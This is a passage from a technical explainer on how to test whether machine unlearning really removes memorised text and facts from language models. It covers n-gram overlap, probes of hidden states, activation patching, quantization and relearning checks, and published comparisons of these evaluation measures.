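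Russinovich and Salem trained four models, with 6 to 8 billion weights each, to recite ten synthetic articles of about 380 words. They then applied Obliviate, prompted the models from several starting points, with both greedy decoding and sampling, and recorded the longest match for each article. It fell from more than 360 words to four or five. On excerpts from ten well-known books that the models had already memorised, it fell to between two and five words. Russinovich and Salem call this measure the longest common subsequence, which normally allows gaps. But with gaps allowed, two long English texts share far more than five words in order by chance, so the figures presumably refer to unbroken runs.

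A close copy can share only short runs of words with the original. If a model recited a 380-word article but changed every sixth word, the longest shared run would be five words and the edit distance would be about 63. Russinovich and Salem report an edit distance of just over 60 for the synthetic articles, so those two measures alone are consistent with such a copy. Their other measure, ROUGE-2, counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and such a copy would keep about two thirds of them. On the book excerpts, ROUGE-2 fell to negligible levels, and in one example from the paper the text goes in a completely different direction. For the books at least, the model does not seem to be producing lightly edited copies.

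For this goal, low n-gram overlap is the right measure of success, and a high KnowMem score is desirable. By this standard, NPO's VerbMem of 0.3 on MUSE News is what the developer wanted, and the drop in KnowMem from 63.7 to 41.3 is unwanted damage. Scores stayed within about 1 percent on the general benchmarks that Russinovich and Salem used, but testing whether a model still knows the plot of a particular novel requires questions about that novel.

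Low overlap still shows only how the model responds to the prompts the tester tried. Russinovich and Salem used prefixes of 8 to 20 tokens, while the extraction studies described earlier often used 50 or more, which is a harder test for an unlearned model to pass. They designed Obliviate for ordinary use and acknowledge that a determined attacker might still extract the text.

### Questions that nobody asked

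A clean result on paraphrased questions has the same weakness as a clean n-gram test: another wording might still succeed. A language model's paraphrases may also cover only a small part of the ways people ask things. Choi and colleagues told their model to change the sentence structure and not to copy more than three consecutive words. Even so, the original and reworded questions had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.50, and many of the differences were as small as "writer" for "author". Their caution was reasonable, since a freer paraphrase might have asked for a different fact. But their test provides little evidence about questions in another language, or about indirect questions such as "Could a musician have practised on the Harrow Lane ferry?"

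The questions also test only some of the facts in a text. TOFU's questions cover most of each short invented biography, but MUSE has only 100 questions for a whole collection of news articles, so a model could answer them all wrong and still retain thousands of other details.

Di Gennaro and colleagues found a case in which tests of both wording and content missed what a model had kept. After unlearning with SimNPO on MUSE Books, the model scored 0.0 on both VerbMem and KnowMem. The researchers then stored its weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory that rounds each weight to one of a few values. With no further training and the same prompts and questions, VerbMem rose to 71.3 and KnowMem to 34.0, while the retrained model scored 14.0 and 24.4 at the same precision. Rounding had undone much of the unlearning, so the novels' wording must still have been in the weights when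 the model scored zero.

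## Looking for the passage in the model's hidden states

Rounding an unlearned model's weights happened to bring back the text of the Harry Potter novels. Someone who has the weights can also look for leftover text directly in the model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes before its output. One tool for this is a probe, a small model trained to read information out of hidden states. Another is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one model into another to see what changes. Both can find information that n-gram matching misses, but it is hard to show that this information comes from the unlearned model rather than the probe or the other model.

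### How the last step can hide an answer

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a new hidden state from the one below. After the last layer, a matrix called the decoder turns the final hidden state into words. The decoder has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the hidden state to get a score for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities:

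P(token i) = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score of j) over all tokens j)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the tokens' scores. Adding 3 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Moving the hidden state in a direction that raises every token's score equally therefore has no effect on the output, whatever information that direction carries.

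Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the vocabulary only three words. The original model has learned from the ferry story that nobody had paid for the piano and that the animals on board were goats. When asked about the unpaid item, it computes the hidden state (1, 1). When asked about the animals, it computes (1, −1). Unlearning changes the decoder and nothing else:

| Word | Decoder row before | Decoder row after |
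|---|---|---|
| piano | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| goats | (0, −3) | (0, 3) |
| tickets | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

Before unlearning, the state (1, 1) gives the three words scores of 3, −3 and 1, so the model answers "piano" with a probability of 88 percent. The state (1, −1) gives "goats" the same 88 percent. After unlearning, the scores are 3, 3 and 4 for one question and −3, −3 and −2 for the other. For both questions, "tickets" now gets 58 percent and the other two words get 21 percent each, but the second number in the hidden state is still 1 when the answer is "piano" and −1 when it is "goats".

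### The theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The unit here is the nat, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives 0.69 nats of information.

Let S be the content of the answer, R the final hidden state, Z the token that the model outputs, and C the prompt plus any text written so far. Now pick one direction in the space of hidden states. Let μ be the average position along it for a given answer, and τ² the variance of the random noise around that average. Finally, let ε measure how unevenly a step of length 1 in this direction changes the tokens' scores: it is the largest change in any score after subtracting the best common shift. Then:

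I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ) ÷ τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If μ is normally distributed with 15 times the variance of the noise, the hidden state carries at least ½ ln 16, or 1.39 nats, of information, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. The decoder doesn't affect this minimum, but it does affect the maximum for the output, which falls to zero as ε does. Changing the decoder can therefore remove the answer from the output while leaving all of it in the hidden state.

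In the ferry example, ε is zero. If the second numbers in the new decoder rows were 3.1, 2.9 and 3, ε would be 0.1. If the two questions are equally common, the variance of μ is 1, so the output could carry at most 0.01 nats of information about the answer, while the hidden state carries 0.69. The probability of "piano" would be 23 percent after one question and 19 percent after the other.

The theorem's assumptions don't fit a real language model well. It requires noise that is independent of the prompt, but a model normally computes its hidden states from the prompt without randomness. Also, if the possible answers form a finite list, such as years, the entropy power is zero and so is the minimum. The two-dimensional example needs neither assumption and leads to the same conclusion. Both, however, show only what could happen. Methods such as NPO change weights throughout the model, so only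 experiments can show whether they leave the answer in the hidden states.

### A new decoder for every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran such experiments with what they call a generative probe. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a separate decoder, starting from a copy of the model's own, to produce the correct answers from that layer's hidden states. They used 80 percent of the forget-set questions for training and the other 20 percent for testing. At test time, the probe generated answers token by token, and the researchers scored them much as they would score the model's own output.

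NPO, SAM and SURE cut the overlap between the models' output and the deleted articles to almost nothing on MUSE News, but probes on several inner layers still recovered a good deal of the articles' wording. On questions about the articles, probes on the last few layers scored higher than the models' own answers for every unlearning method.

One question asks in what year, according to Elton John, the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced 2005. The models unlearned with SimNPO and SAM answered 2000 and 2001, respectively, but the probes produced 2005 for both.

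This result does not necessarily mean that the deleted fact survived in three models, because a model never trained on the BBC article could predict the year of the stag party from the year of the ceremony. John and Furnish entered into a civil partnership in December 2005, and newspapers around the world reported it, so Llama 2, the base model in these experiments, had very probably learned that date before its training on the article.

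Earlier work mostly used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest sum. The WMDP paper tested RMU this way with multiple-choice questions, and the probes recovered little from any layer. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model can fail such a test merely because unlearning has scrambled the ranking of a few options at one position. On WMDP's biology questions, a model unlearned with RMU chose the right option 31.2 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. Models unlearned with SimNPO and NPO scored 41.6 and 42.5 percent. But when the researchers removed the options and trained generative probes to write out the answers, the probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

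### Could the probe supply the answer?

A generative probe could learn some of the answers, or at least how to guess them, from its training questions. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so each decoder contains about 131 million weights. MUSE News has only 100 questions, and 80 of them are used to train the probe.

TOFU makes this even easier because it has 20 questions about each invented author, and a random split by question leaves about 16 of them in the probe's training data. Several of their answers may mention the author's genre or birthplace. The probe can then learn to associate the author with, say, historical fiction and correctly answer a held-out question about genre, even if unlearning had removed the fact from the model. Splitting the questions by author would prevent this.

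The obvious control is to train the same probe on the retrained model, which was never trained on the forget set. If the probe recovers just as much from that model, its score is no evidence of memory. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original model but report no probe results for a retrained one, so we can't tell how much of a probe's score is retained memory. On MUSE News, the retrained model scores about 33 on the questions and 21 on the wording without any probe, so a probe on an unlearned model would have to score well above those figures to show that any memory had survived.

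Comparisons between methods are more informative, because if the same kind of probe, trained the same way, recovers more from one model than from another, the hidden states must differ. PARS, the researchers' own unlearning method, trains the model to make such probes fail. For the question about the stag party, the probe on its hidden states produced "2 Silicon Valley techies", so the probe evidently doesn't supply every answer by itself. However, PARS trained against probes on four layers of this model, including the one in the example. The information may be gone from that layer, or it may remain in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

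### Probes that never see the deleted text

Another way to meet the objection is to keep the deleted material out of the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with artificial sequences, generated by rules that expand abstract symbols into strings of tokens. The researchers fine-tune a model on sequences that use only some of the rules, and treat the others as deleted. They then train a linear probe to identify a symbol from the model's hidden states, using only sequences built with the kept rules. To test the probe, they rebuild one part of such a sequence with a deleted rule for the same symbol. The probe can't have learned anything about that rule, so it succeeds only if the model still represents the deleted rule in the same way as the kept ones.

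The equivalent for TOFU would be to train a probe to predict the retained authors' genres from the model's hidden states, then test it on the deleted authors. A high score would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten them, but a low score would be less conclusive because the model might still represent the deleted facts in some other way.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, apply a similar idea to memorised text. Pythia-70M, a very small open model, can recite the opening of the MIT software licence. For this and several other memorised texts, the researchers write a paraphrase in the same style, which the model has not memorised. They train a linear probe to tell the memorised versions from the paraphrases, leaving out one text at a time, and test it on the text they left out, so the probe has to detect some general sign of memorisation to succeed.

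A probe can tell apart even two paraphrases that the model has not memorised, so the researchers subtract the probe's accuracy on such pairs. With seven texts, the remaining gap in accuracy averaged 0.323 across the layers of Pythia-70M. But it averaged 0.188 in a copy of the model with random weights, which has memorised nothing, so more than half of the average gap may come from the texts and the model's architecture. The middle layers provide better evidence. At the fourth layer the trained model's gap was 0.643, while the random model's gap was largest in the first layer and slightly negative in the last.

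The researchers then removed the direction that the probe reads from the hidden states at the fourth layer. The gap fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model could still recite the texts almost as well, and the average probability of each token fell by at most 11 percent. So the probe detects a sign of memorisation that the model hardly uses when it recites, and it can't show whether anyone could recover a passage after unlearning. In a small model trained to recite a single sentence, five unlearning methods changed the output but left the probe's accuracy at 100 percent. This result is evidence that a trace of training remains, and so evidence against claim B, that the model behaves like the retrained one all the way through. It is much weaker evidence about claim C, that nobody can recover the text.

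Unlearning can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. When Rupa and Andy trained models against their probe, a fresh probe's accuracy fell below 50 percent. Such a low accuracy is not proof of complete erasure, because a probe that is wrong 95 percent of the time becomes right 95 percent of the time if we swap its answers. The researchers therefore report the higher of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy. This correction raises the score that chance alone can produce, and so does choosing the best of several layers. In one of their tests on Pythia-70M, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached a corrected accuracy of 0.929 or more about 5 percent of the time.

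### Patching one model's states into another

Activation patching doesn't require training a probe. Lee and colleagues (not the group behind MUSE) introduced the Unlearning Depth Score in May 2026. It uses activation patching to compare the original, retrained and unlearned models.

The tester gives the original model a question from the forget set along with the true answer, and records the log-probability of each token in the part of the answer that states the fact. In stage one, the tester runs the retrained model on the same text and copies its hidden states at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the original model predicts those tokens. The original model then computes the remaining layers. The average fall in log-probability, Δ₁, measures how much information about the fact is in the original model's hidden states at that layer but missing from the retrained model's.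 The tester repeats this for every layer and keeps the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.

Stage two is the same, except that the hidden states come from the unlearned model. This gives a second fall, Δ₂. If unlearning has removed the fact, Δ₂ should be as large as Δ₁. If the fact is still there, the original model can read it from the patched state and Δ₂ should be near zero. The score for one question is a weighted average over the layers:

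Score = Σ Δ₁ × (Δ₂ ÷ Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1) ÷ Σ Δ₁

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. In the paper's example from TOFU, the fact is that an author writes historical fiction. The unlearning method, IdkDPO, trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The table shows five of the layers.

| Layer | Fall with retrained model's state (Δ₁) | Fall with unlearned model's state (Δ₂) | Δ₂ ÷ Δ₁, limited |
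|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

With the retrained model's state at layer 15, the geometric mean probability of the tokens in "historical fiction" falls to about 18 percent of its former value. With the unlearned model's state, it falls only to 65 percent. These five layers alone give a score of 0.862 ÷ 4.249, or 0.20, and the score over all the layers is 0.209. So the unlearned model has kept most of the information it had about this author's genre.

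A simpler method, the logit lens, leads to the opposite conclusion. It applies the original model's decoder directly to the hidden states of each layer, without running the layers in between, and the same example scores 0.801. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the hidden states so that the decoder could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers could shift them back. The two methods agree at the last layer, where no layers remain between the hidden state and the decoder.

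The researchers also checked the score on models that had never undergone unlearning but had seen different shares of the forget set. They used three sizes of Llama.

| Share of the forget set not seen in training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is 1 by definition, because it compares the retrained model with itself. The two middle rows test the score, and their values are close to the true shares. Most probes have not been checked this well. The score also did better than 19 other measures in the researchers' own comparison.

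The unlearning method IdkNLL trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. That answer shares almost no words with the true one, so n-gram matching would count the true answer as forgotten. One model unlearned this way had an average Unlearning Depth Score of 0.076, where a low score means the information is still in the hidden states. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other details, so nearly all the information about those details remained.

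The method needs a retrained model, which an auditor seldom has. Without one, the auditor can skip stage one and average Δ₂ over all layers. Across 150 unlearned models, this average gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the average has no fixed scale, so an auditor could tell which of two models has forgotten more, but not whether either has forgotten enough. The test also needs the original model, which a company may have had to delete to honour the removal request. The researchers tested the score only on TOFU, where the target is a short fact, so nobody knows yet how well it works for a page of a novel.

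### What the receiving model already knows

The Unlearning Depth Score patches hidden states into the original model, which has not unlearned the forget set. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TULIP* that in patching experiments with this design, the receiving model's later layers may complete the answer themselves, because that model already stores the fact. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the patched state contained it.

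They avoided this by patching into a retrained model. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on TOFU without ten of the authors it covers, then had both predict the answers about those ten authors one token at a time. The retrained copy alone predicted 61 percent of the tokens correctly, since many of them are ordinary words or repeat the question. When the researchers replaced its hidden state at the current position with the other copy's, it predicted all of them correctly. The retrained copy had not been trained on these authors, so the information it needed for the other 39 percent must have come from the patched state. The layer from which this worked reliably varied a lot from token to token.

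The objection weakens the Unlearning Depth Score but doesn't invalidate it. Stage one also patches states into the original model, and the score counts only layers where that model does worse with the retrained model's state. At those layers, the original model evidently can't complete the whole answer by itself. But a state patched from the unlearned model could contain just a hint that helps the original model find the rest, especially since the patch doesn't change the original model's hidden states for the question. A low score therefore shows that the unlearned model has kept something useful about the fact, but not necessarily the fact itself.

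A stricter test would be to patch the unlearned model's states into the retrained model. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because they took their states from a model that still remembered everything. If the retrained model then produced the deleted fact, that would be very strong evidence that the unlearned model still contained it. Failure to produce the fact wouldn't show that it was gone, since the unlearned model might still contain it in a form that the retrained model's layers can't use.

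### When the probe finds nothing

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough that they could follow every step. It compresses 16 numbers into four, then estimates the original 16 from those. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one of the 16, called B. In 100 of their networks, B and another number, A, were represented along the same direction in the compressed state, with opposite signs.

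When the researchers kept the compression step fixed during this training, the network appeared to forget B. Its output for B scored 0.505 at separating inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring one number in the last step, the constant added to B's score, raised this to 0.815, which shows that the signal for B was still present but below the level needed to produce any output.

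They also tried a change that made the network output the size of B's score without its sign. The output for B rose sharply, but it rose more for inputs that contained only A, and the separation fell to 0.159. A tester who looked only at inputs containing B would have thought the memory had returned. The same mistake is possible with a language model. If an intervention makes a model answer "a piano" when asked about the Harrow Lane ferry, the tester should check that it doesn't give the same answer about other ferries.

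In another experiment, the researchers let the compression step change and trained the network on only the other 15 outputs. B interfered with those outputs, so training shrank its contribution to almost nothing. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.508, but a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.718, down from 0.931. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that B was gone. The remaining trace was fragile, since a small amount of random noise brought the second probe down to chance as well.

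Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave this way. Their network is tiny, B is a known input rather than a fact spread over many sentences, and restoring the constant requires a saved copy from before the suppression. But one counterexample is enough to show that a failed probe doesn't prove deletion. A probe examines the model's hidden states, which an n-gram test doesn't, but its chance of missing stored information is just as hard to measure.

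### What it means to store a passage

All these tests look for information in individual hidden states, which makes sense for a fact such as a year or a genre. But it isn't obvious that a model stores a 200-word passage as a unit anywhere.

Huang and colleagues investigated this in 2024 with pairs of Pythia models. Both models in a pair started from the same checkpoint and continued training on the same data, but one was also trained many times on a set of new texts and memorised parts of them. The researchers prompted this model with the start of a memorised text and replaced the prompt's hidden states, one at a time, with states from unrelated text. Only some of the memorised tokens depended on the prompt, and their share shrank as the passage went on. If the prompt had triggered the whole passage at once, the replacements should have disrupted every token that followed. Many tokens depended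 mainly on the words just before them, as with "thank you very much" in the Harry Potter example.

The second model in the pair had never seen the texts, but it correctly predicted about a quarter of the 2,000 memorised tokens the researchers examined. For the rest, they patched in hidden states from the model that had memorised the texts. With a state from the last layer, the second model produced the next memorised token 85 percent of the time. Patches sometimes made it produce two memorised tokens in a row, but almost never four, so no single component's state seems to contain the passage. In most layers, over half of the patches that worked still worked when the second model used its own weights to compute that layer's output. Much of what a model uses to recite the text is therefore ordinary language ability, which unlearning is supposed to leave alone.

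Later work suggests that starting a memorised passage and continuing it are partly separate. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits in GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour. They shortened the prompts for memorised Wikipedia passages until the model was one token away from departing from the text, then compared what happened on either side of that point. The circuits that could start a memorised passage could also continue it, but others could only continue it. Each used at most 5 percent of the model's connections.

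If larger models work the same way, an unlearning method might stop a model from starting a passage but leave it able to continue one. An n-gram test that prompts with the opening words would then find no match, but the model could still produce the rest of the passage if the tester supplied a few more words. That would fit what Huang and colleagues found when they varied the prompts. However, both studies used small models, and Lasy and colleagues didn't apply any unlearning.

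On this account, a model that has memorised the ferry sentence has learned to predict "ten" after "left at" and "piano" after "eleven goats and a", rather than storing a copy of the sentence as a file does. It needs no special memory for most of "nobody had paid for", because those words are easy to predict from one another. Forgetting the sentence means losing the few predictions that a retrained model wouldn't make. A test of hidden states therefore has to examine those tokens in particular.

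## How the tests perform on models whose training data is known

Nobody knows for certain what an unlearned model still remembers, so its score can't show whether the test is correct. Researchers therefore try the tests on models whose training data they chose, and check each test's faithfulness and robustness. Faithfulness is how well a test's scores separate models trained with the forget set from models trained without it. Robustness is whether a result of "forgotten" stays the same after someone compresses the model or trains it a little further.

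### Separating two pools of models

Suppose a tester trains three models on a text and three others without it. A test gives the first three scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the others 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3. Of the nine possible pairs with one model from each group, the model that saw the text scores higher in eight. This share, about 0.89, is the test's AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every model trained on the text scores higher than every model trained without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a test that gives every model in the first group 0.201 and every model in the second 0.200 also has an AUC of 1.

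Dorna and colleagues used this method in 2025 to compare 12 measures, as part of their OpenUnlearning library. They trained 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B on the invented biographies in TOFU, 30 with the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set and 30 without.

The training data varied across the models so that a measure couldn't succeed just by detecting the data's format. Of the models that learned the facts, ten were trained on the original questions and answers, ten on reworded answers, and ten on encyclopedia-style biographies containing the same facts. Of the other 30, ten were trained only on the retain set, ten on the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget-set questions, and ten on the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities.

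ROUGE, the usual overlap score for a model's free output, had an AUC of 0.79, which means that in about one in five pairs of models, the one that had never seen the facts scored higher than the one that had. Comparing the output with a reworded version of the true answer raised ROUGE's AUC to 0.89. Exact memorisation, the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one, reached 0.90. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of the answer the tester must supply before the model can finish it, reached 0.92. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, had the highest AUC, at 0.95.

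With 30 models of each kind, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. The error is probably larger here, because many of the models differ only in learning rate or length of training, so the order of the best few measures could easily change in another experiment.

### Compression and relearning

None of those 60 models had undergone unlearning. A high AUC shows that a measure can detect ordinary memory, but it may miss a memory that unlearning has suppressed. To check this, Dorna and colleagues took about 400 models unlearned with eight methods, then compressed them or trained them further. They left out models that had lost more than 20 percent of their general usefulness. For each measure, they kept only the models that had forgotten according to that measure.

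Compression stores each weight at 4-bit precision, which allows only 16 values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.2 and 0.4, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both numbers round to 0.4, so compression cancels the change. Compression adds no information about the forget set, so if a model's memory score rises afterwards, the earlier low score was misleading. The compression score is the memory score before compression divided by the memory score afterwards, capped at 1.

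Relearning in this experiment means one pass of training on all 400 question-and-answer pairs in the forget set. Any model would learn something from that, so the researchers gave the retrained model the same training and compared the two:

Relearning score = rise in the retrained model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score

The relearning score also has a maximum of 1. If the retrained model's ROUGE rises by 0.05 and the unlearned model's by 0.10, the score is 0.5. The unlearned model has improved twice as fast, which suggests that it still had some knowledge that helped it relearn, even when its ROUGE score indicated that it had forgotten.

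ROUGE scored 0.93 for compression but 0.48 for relearning, while extraction strength scored 0.95 and 0.68. Dorna and colleagues then combined faithfulness and robustness with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. On this combined score, extraction strength ranked first of the 12 measures with 0.85 and exact memorisation ranked second with 0.80. ROUGE scored 0.70.

ROUGE's 0.93 for compression is an average, so it can hide cases like the Harry Potter example, where compression raised a model's score for wording from 0.0 to 71.3. The average would still be 0.93 if 93 models in a hundred didn't change at all and the other seven went from reciting nothing to reciting fluently.

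### The 2026 re-evaluation

Lee and colleagues, the group behind the Unlearning Depth Score, repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. They kept the basic design but objected to the robustness formulas, which penalise a measure only when its score rises too much. Compression can damage a model's writing, and then ROUGE falls whatever the model remembers. The old formula gave such a fall full marks. The new ones penalise changes in both directions:

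Compression score = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (after + before)

Relearning score = 1 − |U − R| ÷ (|U| + |R|)

U and R are the changes in the unlearned and retrained models' scores. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Faithfulness (AUC) | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.064 | 0.209 |
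| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |

The Unlearning Depth Score, which is computed by copying hidden states from one model into another, ranked first. Its inventors also ran the evaluation and wrote the new formulas, so an independent replication would be useful. Extraction strength had the best overall score of any measure that uses only the unlearned model's outputs.

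Relearning causes most of the spread in the last column. Paraphrased ROUGE, for example, separates the two pools better than plain ROUGE does and is stable under compression, but the relearning test lowers its overall score from about 0.89 to 0.209, the second worst of the 20.

Under the new formula, a relearning score of 0.2 corresponds to an unlearned model whose ROUGE rises nine times as much as the retrained model's. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models had kept enough knowledge to recover quickly. That is probably true of many of them, but ROUGE can also rise quickly because a model stops refusing to answer. If unlearning has taught a model to answer "I don't know", its ROUGE starts near zero. Once relearning stops the refusals, its ROUGE can rise to around 0.4, the level Qwen2.5 7B reached before it had seen any of TOFU, without the model recovering any facts. The retrained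 model never refused, so its ROUGE doesn't rise for this reason. Extraction strength is less affected because a model that merely writes in full sentences still can't finish an answer that ends with an unfamiliar fact.

Robustness scores from the two evaluations are not comparable, because both the formula and the models changed. A membership inference test based on the model's loss scored 0.48 for compression in 2025 and 0.935 in 2026. Dorna and colleagues compressed only models unlearned at a low learning rate, whose small weight changes are the easiest for rounding to cancel, while Lee and colleagues' 150 models covered a range of learning rates. ROUGE's relearning score fell from 0.48 to 0.203. The new formula can't explain that drop if the models recovered too fast, because it gives such models higher scores than the old one did. In the example above, where the rises were 0.05 and 0.10,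 it gives 0.67 instead of 0.5.

Both evaluations nevertheless agree that extraction strength and exact memorisation are more reliable overall than any form of ROUGE.

### Why supplying the true text helps

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks two models "What had nobody paid for on the Harrow Lane ferry?" The reference answer is "Nobody on the Harrow Lane ferry had paid for the piano", which has 11 words. Model 1 has learned a wrong answer, as ten of Dorna and colleagues' models did, and writes "Nobody on the Harrow Lane ferry had paid for the tickets". Model 2 has learned the fact from a biography of the ferry and writes "It was the piano that was still unpaid for". Model 2 can complete the reference answer exactly if the tester supplies "Nobody on", but it would not have chosen either word itself.

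| | ROUGE-L recall | Exact memorisation | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (doesn't know) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Model 2 (knows) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

ROUGE ranks the two models in the wrong order, by a wide margin. Model 1 gets credit for ten words that mostly repeat the question, while Model 2 gets almost none because it phrased the answer differently. Supplying the opening words of the true text solves the second problem, because Model 2 then only has to predict what comes next and its score no longer depends on how it would have phrased the answer.

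Exact memorisation still has the first problem, since 10 of the 11 tokens in the reference are easy for Model 1 to predict. Extraction strength avoids it here because the tester has to keep supplying words until the model can complete the rest without a mistake. Model 1 gets the last word wrong, so the easy words before it add nothing to its score. TOFU answers often put the fact near the end, as in "predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction", which suits this measure. In both evaluations, the three measures rank in the order this example suggests, with extraction strength first and ROUGE last.

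The same reasoning helps to explain the relearning scores. A model's free output depends heavily on its first few words. If unlearning has changed only those words, the output shares little with the true answer until further training restores them, and then the whole answer can return at once. A measure that supplies the opening words can detect the rest of the answer earlier. The model may then not count as having forgotten under that measure, which also excludes it from the measure's robustness test.

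A lower result on a reliable measure is not always better. Dorna and colleagues combined four of their best measures into a single score for forgetting. Gradient difference scored 0.97 and the retrained model only 0.31. Gradient difference came first when they ranked eight unlearning methods by this score and general usefulness, but last when they added membership inference tests, which compare each method with the retrained model. SimNPO came first in the second ranking, with a forgetting score of 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model's.

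### From short answers to long passages

Both evaluations test whether a measure can detect facts, which is partly the wrong way to evaluate a test of wording. In the 2025 experiment, 20 of the 30 models that counted as remembering had learned the facts from reworded answers or biographies and had never seen the sentences that ROUGE compared with their output. A low ROUGE score for such a model is wrong about the fact but not about the wording.

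This could explain much of ROUGE's poor result. Its overall AUC of 0.79 is the average of its AUCs for the three groups of ten models, so it could have perfectly identified the ten trained on the original answers and averaged only about 0.69 on the other two groups. The AUC for the first ten would be the relevant one for somebody who wants to know whether a model can still write out a page of a novel.

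An overlap score is also more informative on long passages, because the words any competent writer would use make up a much smaller share of a recited chapter than of a one-sentence answer about a novelist's genre. On both the novels and the news articles in MUSE, the original model scored far higher for wording than the retrained model. Each comparison uses a single pair of models rather than pools of 30, but the gaps are so wide that ROUGE would probably separate two such pools almost perfectly.

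Extraction strength may lose its advantage on long passages, because a single mistake near the end can bring it close to zero. If a model remembers all of a 200-word passage except the 190th word, its extraction strength is 0.05, although exact memorisation is 0.995 and ROUGE recall is at least 0.945. So for long passages it makes sense to report exact memorisation alongside extraction strength, or to compute extraction strength on short stretches.

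The faithfulness of an overlap test on long passages is probably better than the TOFU figures suggest, although those passages came from models that nobody had tried to make forget. There is less reason to expect better robustness, because a long passage gives the test no advantage if the unlearned model never starts to recite it.

### A different ranking for image-and-text models

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, using a benchmark of personal profiles called MLLMU-Bench. Two overlap scores ranked highest, BLEU with an overall score of 0.950 and ROUGE-L with 0.921. ROUGE-L had an AUC of 0.870 and a relearning score of 0.964, far above the 0.203 that ROUGE got in Lee and colleagues' evaluation.

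The researchers didn't compare BLEU with extraction strength or exact memorisation, the measures that had done best on text. That omission doesn't explain why ROUGE itself did so much better.

The training data may be part of the reason. Dorna and colleagues trained some models on facts with reworded answers. Chen and colleagues (not the group behind ParaPO) also trained some models on altered facts, but their paraphrased version reworded the questions and kept the answers. Another of their versions expanded each answer into two or three sentences using only the facts already in it. A model trained on the original answer will produce output that shares more words with it, so Chen and colleagues' design favors BLEU and ROUGE. They acknowledge that the success of these measures may depend on how closely the output's wording matches the reference.

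They also calculated the compression score differently. They first converted each measure so that a high number means "forgotten", which makes changes in a low overlap score proportionally smaller. Suppose compression doubles a model's overlap from 0.05 to 0.10. On the original scale, the overlap before compression is half the overlap after it, so the measure's compression score is 0.5. On the converted scale, the values are 0.95 before and 0.90 after, and dividing the second by the first gives a compression score of about 0.95. This raises BLEU's compression score the most, because BLEU is often close to zero for free text. The conversion doesn't affect the relearning score, which compares changes, because a rise of 0.05 on one scale is a fall of 0.05 on the other.

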